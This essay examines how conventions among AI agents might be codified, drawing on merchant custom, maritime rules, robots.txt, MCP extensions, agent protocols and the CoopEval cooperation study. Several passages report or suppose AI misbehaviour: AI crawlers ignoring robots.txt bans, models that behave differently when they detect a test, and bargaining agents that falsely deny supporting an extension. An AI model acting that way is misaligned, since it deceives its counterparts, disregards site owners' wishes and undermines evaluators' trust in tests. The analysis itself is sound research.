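A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay an exporter who hands over certain documents, such as a shipping company's receipt for the goods. Banks in different countries had developed different habits, and in 1933 the International Chamber of Commerce, a business association in Paris, published common rules. The rules apply because banks write them into each letter of credit, not because they are law. The Chamber has also changed the practice it recorded. Its 1993 edition gave banks up to seven working days to check the documents, and the 2007 edition cut this to five. Banks can agree on such changes fairly easily, because a bank that checks documents in one deal often presents them in the next.

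The Uniform Commercial Code, which American states began adopting in the 1950s, has courts consider the customs of the trade and how the two parties have behaved towards each other before. Its main drafter, Karl Llewellyn, wanted judges to read a contract as people in that trade would. Nobody has to compile the customs in advance, because the parties prove them in each case. This could matter for AI agents even if nobody writes a standard. If the wholesaler's agent has taken back unsold fish for months without anyone at the company noticing, the restaurant could argue in court that returns are part of the deal.

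The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein studied whether merchants want their customs enforced in this way. In *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001), she found that American cotton merchants had almost entirely left the public legal system. Most of their contracts use one of several privately written sets of rules, and the merchants' own tribunals settle disputes. In the grain trade, which she had studied earlier, arbitrators were reluctant to let customs decide a case even though they were experts who knew those customs well.

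As Gillette (2004) summarises her explanation, merchants follow customs to show that they are cooperative, but want a strict reading of the contract once they are in a legal dispute. For example, the hotel's agent might accept a late change of day nine times in ten as a favour. If the trade association sees this in the logs and records it as a right, the hotel can no longer refuse a partner that abuses it, and may regret having been generous.

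Bernstein also doubts that many customs are as general as the Code assumes. When trade associations for hay, grain, textiles and silk tried to write down their customs about a century ago, their members often disagreed about what common terms meant. In *Custom in the Courts*, Bernstein (2015) reviewed the trade-usage cases that courts decided under the Code from 1970 to 2007 and called the factual assumptions behind the Code's approach highly questionable. According to Gillette, the Code's defenders reply that custom has a broad influence on commerce and that Bernstein has at most found conditions in which the approach does worse. Either way, a body that codifies agents' habits would have to ask the companies which habits they want enforced, because it can't learn that from a log of past deals.

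### Steering rules at sea

Sailors had customs for keeping ships apart long before any legislature wrote them down. According to Albro's 1893 law thesis, *The Steering and Sailing Rules for Preventing Collisions at Sea*, the English Admiralty Court already applied these customs as part of general maritime law. Likewise, before 1838 American courts generally blamed the unlit ship when it collided with a lit one, even though no US statute required ships to carry lights.

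Steamships upset these arrangements because much of the custom depended on wind direction, and steamships can steer without regard to the wind. In 1831 a committee of the House of Commons suggested some rules for steamers. Irish Waterways History's *The rules of the road* (2019) reproduces a later official report, which noted that nobody had adopted them and that accidents were frequent. The U.S. Naval Institute (1981) recounts that American cities and states passed their own rules, which often conflicted from port to port.

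In 1840 Trinity House, the corporation that runs England's lighthouses, drew up rules for ships that, according to du Port, followed common practice. If two steamers risked colliding, each had to turn right, so that they passed left side to left side. Parliament gave the rules legal force in 1846, but the steamer rule proved badly flawed, partly because it treated ships meeting head-on the same as ships whose paths crossed.

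Britain and France replaced it in 1863 with a code that kept the right turn for ships meeting head-on. The British draft had left steamers on crossing paths to their captains' judgement, but the final text adopted a French proposal that one of the two should have the duty to keep clear. The most useful change therefore came from negotiators, not custom. The code still gave custom a role in Article 20, which held crews responsible for any precaution required by "the ordinary Practice of Seamen", as the Otago Provincial Gazette's *Maritime Navigation Regulations* printed it for New Zealand that May.

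Other countries copied the code, and the order of its rules hardly changed until governments rewrote it as a treaty in 1972. The United States adopted it in 1864 for all its waters, but later updated the rules for the high seas separately from those for the Great Lakes and other inland waters. By the mid-twentieth century, a ship leaving an American port could be subject to three conflicting sets of rules on its way to the open sea. Congress didn't unify the inland rules until 1980.

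### Custom after a treaty

The statute of the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, distinguishes codification from "progressive development". Codification means precisely stating rules that states already follow in extensive practice. Progressive development means drafting rules where practice is still thin. In the salmon example, the day's notice is codification, while the rule about who pays the driver is development. A treaty binds only the states that join it, but custom also binds states that don't join, unless they have objected from early on. Few codifying treaties have attracted truly broad participation, according to *Customary International Law in the Reasoning of International Courts and Tribunals*, but this matters less when a treaty only records custom.

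To prove a custom, lawyers need to show that states follow a general practice and accept it as law. In 1970 the American lawyer Richard Baxter noticed that, paradoxically, a treaty rule becomes harder to prove as custom when more states join the treaty. Members' obedience shows only that they are keeping the treaty, so the proof has to come from outsiders, and fewer of them remain. Suppose that 20 of 100 developers sign the cancellation rule. If 64 of the other 80 give a day's notice anyway, the habit clearly doesn't depend on signing. If 97 sign, only three developers remain whose behaviour could show this.

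Thirlway (2017), in *Professor Baxter's Legacy*, finds no dispute between states that depended on the paradox. It hardly matters when a treaty recorded an existing custom, since states outside the treaty that behave accordingly are following that custom. It could matter when the treaty created the practice. Developers would face the question if a standard expired and they wanted to know whether agents would keep following the rule without it. Unlike diplomats, they can delete the rule from a test copy of an agent's instructions and see what the copy does, although this won't work if training has built the rule into the model.

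### robots.txt

The case closest to AI agents is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells other people's crawlers which pages to leave alone. Crawlers are programs that fetch web pages automatically, usually for search engines. Illyes recounts in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* that Martijn Koster came up with the idea in 1994 after crawlers had overwhelmed his website. Other site owners added suggestions, search engines adopted it, and it worked as a standard for over 20 years without an official body behind it.

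The file consists of groups of rules. Each group names a crawler, or uses an asterisk for all crawlers without a group of their own, and lists the paths they may or may not visit. The salmon wholesaler could bar every crawler except one search engine's from its price list. The file cannot block a crawler that ignores it.

In 2022 the IETF published the rules as an official standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (RFC 9309). Koster, Illyes and two colleagues wrote it, and three of the four work at Google. They kept the existing rules and filled in details, such as how long a crawler may rely on an old copy of the file (normally a day at most) and what it should do if it can't get the file. They write that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, and warn that the rules don't control access.

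Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler may treat a whole site as open if the site refuses to hand over its robots.txt file. A site that turns away every robot therefore counts as having no objection to crawling, which is probably the opposite of what its owner meant. In November 2026, AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular websites and first counted 715 such refusals as bans on AI crawlers. It reported that 25.2% of sites blocked GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI. Four days later it applied the standard's reading, and the figure fell to 16.8% of the 6,368 sites whose files it could read.

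The original arrangement benefited both site owners and search engines, because search engines sent visitors in return for the pages they copied. AI weakened that exchange. *terms.txt* (2026) cites Pew research on American users in March 2025, who clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't. The file lets an owner keep a crawler off a page, but it has no field for purpose, so the owner can't allow copying for search while refusing it for training unless the company runs a separate crawler for each. AI companies also never agreed on how to read the file, and the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) found considerable differences between them.

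### Do AI crawlers obey?

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), researchers changed a website's robots.txt file in stages and measured how far bots complied, with 1 as full compliance. AI search crawlers complied less as the rules became more restrictive. They scored 0.90 when the file asked for a 30-second pause between pages, 0.67 when it limited them to part of the site, and 0.35 when it banned them. Because a bot that rarely visits will leave 30 seconds between pages by accident, the researchers also measured behaviour under the original file.

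TollBit, which sells bot monitoring and licensing to publishers and so has a commercial interest in the problem, has tracked its customers' sites since then. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times an earlier figure. Digiday gives TollBit's number for the last quarter as 30%. For the first half of 2026, PPC Land (2026) reports that roughly 15% of identified page-fetching bots reached forbidden pages in Europe. That last figure covers only one region and one type of bot, so it doesn't show that compliance has improved.

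Some companies don't accept that robots.txt covers every type of bot. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the file may not apply when ChatGPT opens a page at a user's request. Some of Google's user-triggered programs ignore it too. This reading is arguably reasonable, since a person with a browser doesn't consult robots.txt either, but in 1994 nobody had to decide whether an assistant that visits a page for one customer counts as a crawler. The question is getting more important, as traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, according to a security firm cited by Fortune (2026).

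Studies of the large training crawlers are more encouraging. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites evidence that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the instructions as written. These companies have reputations to protect and return to the same sites repeatedly. Even so, publishers have lost patience, and Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that more of them now block all bots by default.

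### Writing down a preference about training

The IETF set up a working group, AI Preferences, nearly two years ago to let website owners state how others may use their pages. The group has had trouble defining those uses. A July 2025 meeting was meant to bring its two drafts close to final, according to Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025). The August 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) covered training and search, and still carried a warning that its contents didn't reflect consensus. The next version, in September, had three categories. Keller and Thomson leave open whether anyone must follow a preference.

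On 30 October 2026, without waiting for the working group, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic proposed in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* that a site write an ordinary robots.txt group under a made-up crawler name that stands for AI training. The working group's design instead adds a new kind of line to the file, and Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, notes that Google's software discards lines it doesn't recognise. Kelley's version avoids this problem because crawlers have always had to handle unfamiliar names, so that part of the format still accepts additions.

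Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support the same day, although the proposal has no standing at the IETF. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, expects that it may become the standard in practice, whatever the working group decides. The companies won't all read it alike, as Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, and Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, report:

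| Company | Start | What an opt-out will cover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Late 2026 | Training |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training, alongside its existing crawler controls |
| Google | 2027 | Training, and looking up pages to support Gemini's answers |
| Microsoft | By 2027 | Training, with a separate preference for looking up pages |
| Meta | No commitment | – |

Under the proposal, a blanket ban on all crawlers doesn't count as a training opt-out, so every owner who wants to opt out has to add the new group. Alex Springer, of a publishers' coalition, objects that this permits training by default, and calls the companies' early adoption "the antithesis" of the standards process. Cooper points out that the proposal offers no equivalent signal for search, although its backers include the two companies that run almost the entire web search market. A refusal that singled out search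 or AI answers would cost those two companies more than a refusal of training.

The proposal is still useful, because an owner no longer has to list every crawler by name. It may also gain legal weight, since companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to respecting preferences that software can read. But the companies that the rule restrains wrote it and chose its default.

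### Can anyone codify the habits of AI agents?

Standards bodies may have less time to write down agents' conventions than they had in these cases. Koster's file was in use for 28 years before the IETF standardised it, and the AI Preferences group has spent nearly two years on a handful of definitions. Agents can settle on a convention much faster than that, as they did in the naming game. A new model could also abandon a convention after a standards body surveys current practice but before it publishes the rule. A body that wants to keep up would have to publish often, as MCP's maintainers do, and leave out any habit that hasn't survived at least one change of model.

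Practice also has to be visible. Agents leave better records than sailors did, in their messages and orders, but the records don't contain the rule that produced them. If every joint order in the log is for Monday, the agents may be choosing the restaurant's favourite day, the earliest day proposed or the first working day of the week. All three rules fit the log. But if a café joins and proposes Sunday, the order moves to Sunday under the second rule and stays on Monday under the other two. An association that wrote down the wrong rule would change the custom it was trying to record.

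Unlike merchants, agents can replay a deal a thousand times, so testers could invent the café's order and see what the agents do. They would need each developer's permission to run its agents at that scale, and some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Even so, such tests would settle many questions that Bernstein's merchants could only argue about.

The association can't use tests to decide whose habit should become the rule. If one developer supplies 70% of the purchasing agents and its model happens to choose Monday more often, a count of orders will show a large majority for Monday. Counting developers instead of orders would help a little, though several of them may have built on the same model. A convention can be biased before anyone writes it down, and the written version is harder to challenge because it looks like the considered view of the trade. The association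 could correct for this by asking the hotels, or by tossing a coin between Monday and Thursday, but it would then be making a new rule and could no longer claim the agents had already accepted it.

Writing rules down after customs have formed suits dealings that are frequent and recorded, and in which mistakes do fairly little harm, such as notice periods, the order in which agents speak or the evidence that should accompany a claim about a cold store. Customs form through repetition, but the catastrophic disputes that worry Torges may happen once or not at all, which would leave no practice to write down.

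## Would a small mandatory core with optional extensions work?

Rare disputes don't produce customs that developers can write down, but developers could still agree in advance on what their agents do when talks fail. They could put that rule and a few others in a core that every agent must support, and leave everything else to extensions, which two agents use only if both have them. Suppose the core covers identity, offers and acceptances, and an extension sets rules for joint salmon orders. If the restaurant's and hotel's agents both have the extension, they pool their orders under its rules. If only one has it, they use the core alone, and each company orders separately at the ordinary price. Developers can then replace a bad extension without affecting agents that never adopted it.

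### The narrow waist of the internet

The internet has a small mandatory core, the Internet Protocol (IP). Every application, from email to video calls, sends its data through IP, which runs over many kinds of network, including Wi-Fi, optical fibre and mobile networks. Engineers draw this as an hourglass, with applications at the top, networks at the bottom and IP at the narrow waist.

*On the Hourglass Model* (Beck, 2016; final version 2019) proves that weakening a shared core can only add systems that meet it and can only remove uses it supports. One specification is weaker than another if everything it guarantees follows from the other. Suppose one core requires an agent to state a price and a delivery day, and a stricter core also requires proof that the company can pay. Any system that meets the stricter core also meets the weaker one, so at least as many companies can join under the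 weaker core. But anything that works on the weaker core also works on the stricter one, which might additionally support a service that delivers fish before payment.

Because a thin core involves tradeoffs, Beck recommends listing the uses the core must support and then choosing the weakest core that supports them all, which he calls minimal sufficiency. IP, for example, doesn't detect lost data, and the computers at each end do that with TCP instead. This lets more kinds of network carry IP without taking anything away from applications. The Grid, a framework for sharing computing resources, put more into its core by requiring every user and resource to have a certificate from an approved authority. Beck argues that a core without this rule would have had more possible implementations, but he doesn't settle how much the rule held the Grid back.

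The theorem doesn't explain why the internet supports so many applications its designers never foresaw, which Beck credits to general building blocks that people can combine freely. He lists further limits in BLOG@CACM's *Minimal Sufficiency*, where he recommends the principle for a shared AI infrastructure. Formal specifications often leave out performance and security, and many pairs of specifications can't be ranked because neither follows from the other. A core that puts joint orders on Monday and one that puts them on Thursday are such a pair, so developers can't use the theorem to choose between them.

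### Minimums and extensions in practice

TLS combines a required minimum with options. The browser sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one. To make sure they have one in common, the standard requires a particular method unless a separate standard for a specific use prescribes others, as Packt's *Mandatory-to-implement cipher suites* explains. In TLS 1.3, the required method uses 128-bit AES, and two more are recommended.

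The Model Context Protocol (MCP) formalised a similar division in its July 2026 version. Each extension has a unique name, its own maintainers and its own version numbers, and an agent declares what it supports with every request. MCP's maintainers had first put long-running jobs into the core as an experiment. After use in real products showed that the feature needed a substantial redesign, they moved it to an extension, and everyone who had built on the experimental version had to migrate. The maintainers now expect new features to stabilise as extensions before they enter the core, if they ever do. This also saves developers work, since under the old approach they had to understand and maintain core features they might not need, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*.

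### Agents that write their own extensions

People write MCP's extensions, but language models could write them too. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues built a system called Agora on this idea (*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, 2024). They argue that no single format can be efficient, easy to adopt and able to express anything at once, so agents should use different formats for different jobs. In Agora, agents use ordinary software for common exchanges and plain language for rare ones. For everything in between, they agree on a format and write the software themselves.

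Agora's core, which Yuan and colleagues describe as a minimal message contract, is very small. A message contains the body, an identifier for the protocol it follows, and a list of places to download that protocol. The protocol is a plain-text document, and its identifier is a hash, a short code computed from the text. The hash changes if the text does, so two agents can tell without a central registry whether they are following the same document. An agent that doesn't know the document can download it and have its language model follow the instructions. If that fails, the agents go back to plain language.

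In one demonstration, an agent that manages guided tour bookings asked a weather agent for forecasts. Each exchange in plain language cost $0.020 on average. The two agents then agreed on a format, with a place and date in the question and the temperature, rainfall and general conditions in the answer, and each wrote a program to handle its side. This setup cost $0.043 in total, so it paid for itself by the third query.

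The larger test had 85 assistants and 15 agents that offered services such as taxis and hotel rooms, running on three different models. Marro and colleagues gave them 1,000 requests. Handling these cost $36.23 in plain language and $7.67 with Agora, about a fifth as much. The saving grew during the test because agents shared their protocol documents and needed the models less often.

These savings came on tasks that every agent wanted to complete. No agent was better off with one date format than another, but the restaurant's and hotel's agents would disagree about which delivery rule to put in the document. Still, the basic approach seems to be spreading. Sander and colleagues found that two of the nine agent protocols they studied let agents negotiate formats as they go, and they expect several layers of protocols to coexist in the long run because no single protocol is likely to do everything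 best.

### What a fallback does to bargaining

Suppose there are two extensions for joint orders. The Monday extension is worth 4 to the restaurant and 3 to the hotel, and the Thursday extension is worth 3 to the restaurant and 4 to the hotel. Each agent commits to one without knowing the other's choice. If they choose differently and have no fallback, both get 0.

In the equilibrium where both agents use the same strategy, each insists on its own company's favourite four times in seven. They mismatch 51% of the time, and each expects a payoff of 1.71. If the core gives both companies 2 after a mismatch, each agent insists two times in three, they mismatch 56% of the time, and each expects 2.67. The fallback makes mismatches somewhat more common but much less harmful.

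| Value of the fallback to each | How often each agent insists | How often they mismatch | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 51% | 1.71 |
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 2.20 |
| 2 | 67% | 56% | 2.67 |
| 2.5 | 75% | 63% | 2.88 |
| 2.9 | 92% | 85% | 2.99 |

As with the two AIs that each wanted 60%, a fallback makes insisting less risky. When the other agent insists, an agent gets 3 if it gives way and the fallback if it insists too. By insisting, it loses 3 when there is no fallback, but only 1 when the fallback is worth 2. Once the fallback is worth more than 3, neither agent has a reason to give way, and neither extension gets used.

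In this game a better fallback always raises the average, so the extra failures are worth accepting. They might not be worth it if failures also harm people outside the deal and the fallback doesn't reduce that harm. Renegotiation programs are designed to avoid the extra failures by using a fallback that gives agents no reason to bargain harder.

Tossing a coin to choose between the two extensions would give each agent 3.5 on average, more than any fallback in the table. The core could require a coin toss whenever both agents support both extensions. The agents can do this themselves by each sending a random number in sealed form and then revealing it. They choose Monday if the sum is even and Thursday if it is odd. A developer that expects its agents to win most disputes may refuse to adopt the rule.

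### Forcing the weaker mode

When two parties support both a strong mode and a weak one, somebody may profit by making them use the weak one, which is called a downgrade attack. In the 1990s, American export rules led software makers to include deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption in SSL and early versions of its successor, TLS, and many servers still accepted it two decades later. *Imperfect forward secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan et al., 2015) described an attack on these servers called Logjam.

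The attacker sits between the browser and the server and edits the browser's opening message so that it asks only for export-grade encryption. The server replies with a weak key and signs it. The signature doesn't cover the encryption method, so the browser accepts the reply as part of an ordinary connection. The attacker must then break the weak key before the connection is complete to forge the final check that would otherwise reveal the edit. This was feasible because most of the calculation depended only on a 512-bit number that thousands of independent operators used by default. The researchers did that part once, for the most common number, and could then attack 80% of the servers that accepted this kind of export-grade key.

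Browser makers responded by refusing such short keys. In TLS 1.3, the server also signs the whole exchange so far, including the browser's list as the server received it, so an edited list no longer gets through. TLS 1.3 also protects against attackers who force a connection back to an older version. A server that supports 1.3 but receives a request for an older version puts a fixed marker in its reply, and a browser that supports 1.3 ends the connection if it finds the marker.

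Even this fix had a gap. The tester hkario reported in *ServerHello.random does not include downgrade sentinel when negotiating TLS 1.1 or earlier* that Mozilla's security library left out the marker for the two oldest versions. Programs rarely negotiate those versions, so a missing safeguard there is easy to overlook.

Bargaining agents can be downgraded by their own partners. Suppose the core requires a coin toss when both agents support both extensions. The hotel's agent can claim that it doesn't have the Monday extension. Only Thursday is left, and the restaurant's agent accepts it because 3 is better than a fallback worth 2. The hotel gets 4 instead of an average of 3.5. But if both agents lie, they have no extension in common and get 2 each:

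| | Hotel's agent is honest | Hotel's agent hides Monday |
|---|---|---|
| **Restaurant's agent is honest** | 3.5, 3.5 | 3, 4 |
| **Restaurant's agent hides Thursday** | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |

In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent lies a third of the time and expects a payoff of 3.33. With a fallback worth 0, each would lie only one time in seven and expect 3.43. So once the core settles disputes with a coin toss, a good fallback slightly lowers each agent's expected payoff, because it makes lying safer.

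TLS's remedy, a signature, doesn't work here because it can't show that the hotel agent's message is true, only that nobody altered it on the way. Developers could combine both delivery days and the coin toss in a single extension, so that an agent has all three or none. Denying that it has the extension would then earn the hotel 2 instead of 3.5. Developers could also have each agent publish a signed list of its extensions before it knows whom it will deal with, although a developer might still leave one out on purpose.

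### Which mechanisms help language models cooperate

An extension could include more than a delivery rule, for example a system for enforcing promises. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such mechanisms with six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas, which are games like the Prisoner's Dilemma that set individual gain against joint gain. The researchers tried every combination of models and told each one to maximise its own points.

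With repetition, the same players face each other repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. With reputation, partners change every round, but each player sees what its new partner did recently and, in a richer version, what that partner's earlier partners had done. With mediation, a player can let a third party move for it under a plan everyone can read, such as "cooperate if both players delegate, and defect if only one does".

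Contracts attach payments to moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector normally gets 3 and its partner 0. If a contract makes the defector pay its partner 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the partner with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The models wrote the contracts and mediation plans themselves and voted on which to use.

Tewolde and colleagues scaled the results so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which the better-scoring models gradually became more common:

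| Mechanism | Average across the six models | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, richer version | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, so the differences come from how well the models used them. Reputation did poorly partly because the models were unsure what a partner's record implied, and a longer record made things worse. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so installing a mechanism doesn't guarantee cooperation.

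Contracts did best on average but divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, which is higher than the score for full cooperation because contracts can move points from one player to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice. The weakest model, GPT-4o, scored 0.45 with contracts and 0.24 with mediation. In another game, where cooperating is the better of two equilibria, contracts were the only mechanism that failed to get GPT-4o and Qwen3 to cooperate.

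These results favour putting contracts in an extension, because contracts need somebody to enforce payments and weaker agents may misuse them. Repetition does not need an enforcer, but agents must be able to recognise partners they have met before, and a core could provide a way to do this.

The study tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, as Tewolde stresses in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, so the ranking may change. For example, a reputation system might do better if agents agreed on how to judge one another's records. The study's four dilemmas also differ from the choice between Monday and Thursday, because the players mostly had to make cooperation safe rather than choose between two good deals that favour different sides.

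### What belongs in the core

Identity is the most useful item but also the most likely to make the core too heavy. Systems Approach's *Narrow Waists and Big Ideas* recommends agreeing on the least controversial minimum. IP's designers left out security, and including it would probably have made wide adoption harder without anticipating the real threats. But Beck recalls hearing David Clark, one of the internet's architects, say he regretted the omission.

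A modest compromise is for each agent to sign its messages with its own key, without any authority certifying who owns the key. A restaurant's agent could then check that it is dealing with the same hotel agent as last week. A cheat could start again with a new key, so companies that make larger deals could add certified identities as an extension.

Agents should also declare which version of the core and which extensions they support, and their signatures should cover that declaration so that nobody can change it in transit.

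The core also needs a safe default after a breakdown. In the fish trade, each company could order alone and keep any orders it has already placed. For agents that can do serious damage, the default might be to pause and call in a person before carrying out any threat. Agents will rarely use this default, so developers should test it often. Mozilla's missing marker went unnoticed on a similarly rarely used path.

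Finally, agents must tolerate extensions they don't recognise, and developers can test this by sending random made-up names, as GREASE does for TLS. But ignoring an unknown extension isn't always safe. If the hotel's agent adds a clause under which the restaurant loses its deposit when it cancels, the restaurant's agent shouldn't accept the order while ignoring the clause. In the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, the issuer can mark an extension as critical, and software that doesn't understand it must reject the certificate.

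Some researchers want a larger mandatory core. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, which NeurIPS (2026) lists for a December workshop, proposes a layer that checks what an ambiguous request means against a shared description of the subject. This improved accuracy on ambiguous requests by 13 to 72 percentage points over guessing. For requests that amount to filling in a form, though, an extra round of messages was enough without the shared description. By Beck's test, a core for ordinary purchasing might need only a standard way to ask clarifying questions such as "which Springfield?", and the shared descriptions could go in extensions.

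### Objections to the compromise

Even a small mandatory core can include a mistake. TLS 1.2, published in 2008, required every program to support a method in which anyone who later stole a server's key could decrypt old recordings of its traffic. The current text of TLS 1.3, IETF's *RFC 9846* (2026), no longer allows that kind of key exchange. Engineers could replace it because browser makers and server operators both wanted better encryption, but those who benefited from a delivery rule in the core would defend it. That is a good reason to keep rules for dividing gains out of the core, with the possible exception of the coin toss.

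Another worry is that developers will do only what the core requires. Suppose supporting an extension costs a company 0.3 per deal and a deal under it is worth 3.5. With no fallback, the extension pays for itself once 9% of potential partners have it, since 0.09 × 3.5 is just over 0.3. If companies can fall back on a core deal worth 2, the extension adds only 1.5 per deal, and the threshold rises to 20%. A good core therefore slows the spread of extensions. Developers could offset this by moving widely used extensions into the core from time to time, as MCP's rules allow.

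The fallback may also favour one side. Suppose a hotel chain orders enough salmon to fill a van by itself and gets 3.2 without a joint order. It will never accept the Monday extension, which is worth only 3 to it, while the restaurant will always accept Thursday because its fallback is worth only 2. A core that required a coin toss would give the chain 3.5 on average, which is still more than 3.2, but the chain would do better by refusing the toss and insisting on Thursday. A core with no rule about delivery days can therefore still decide who gets the better day.
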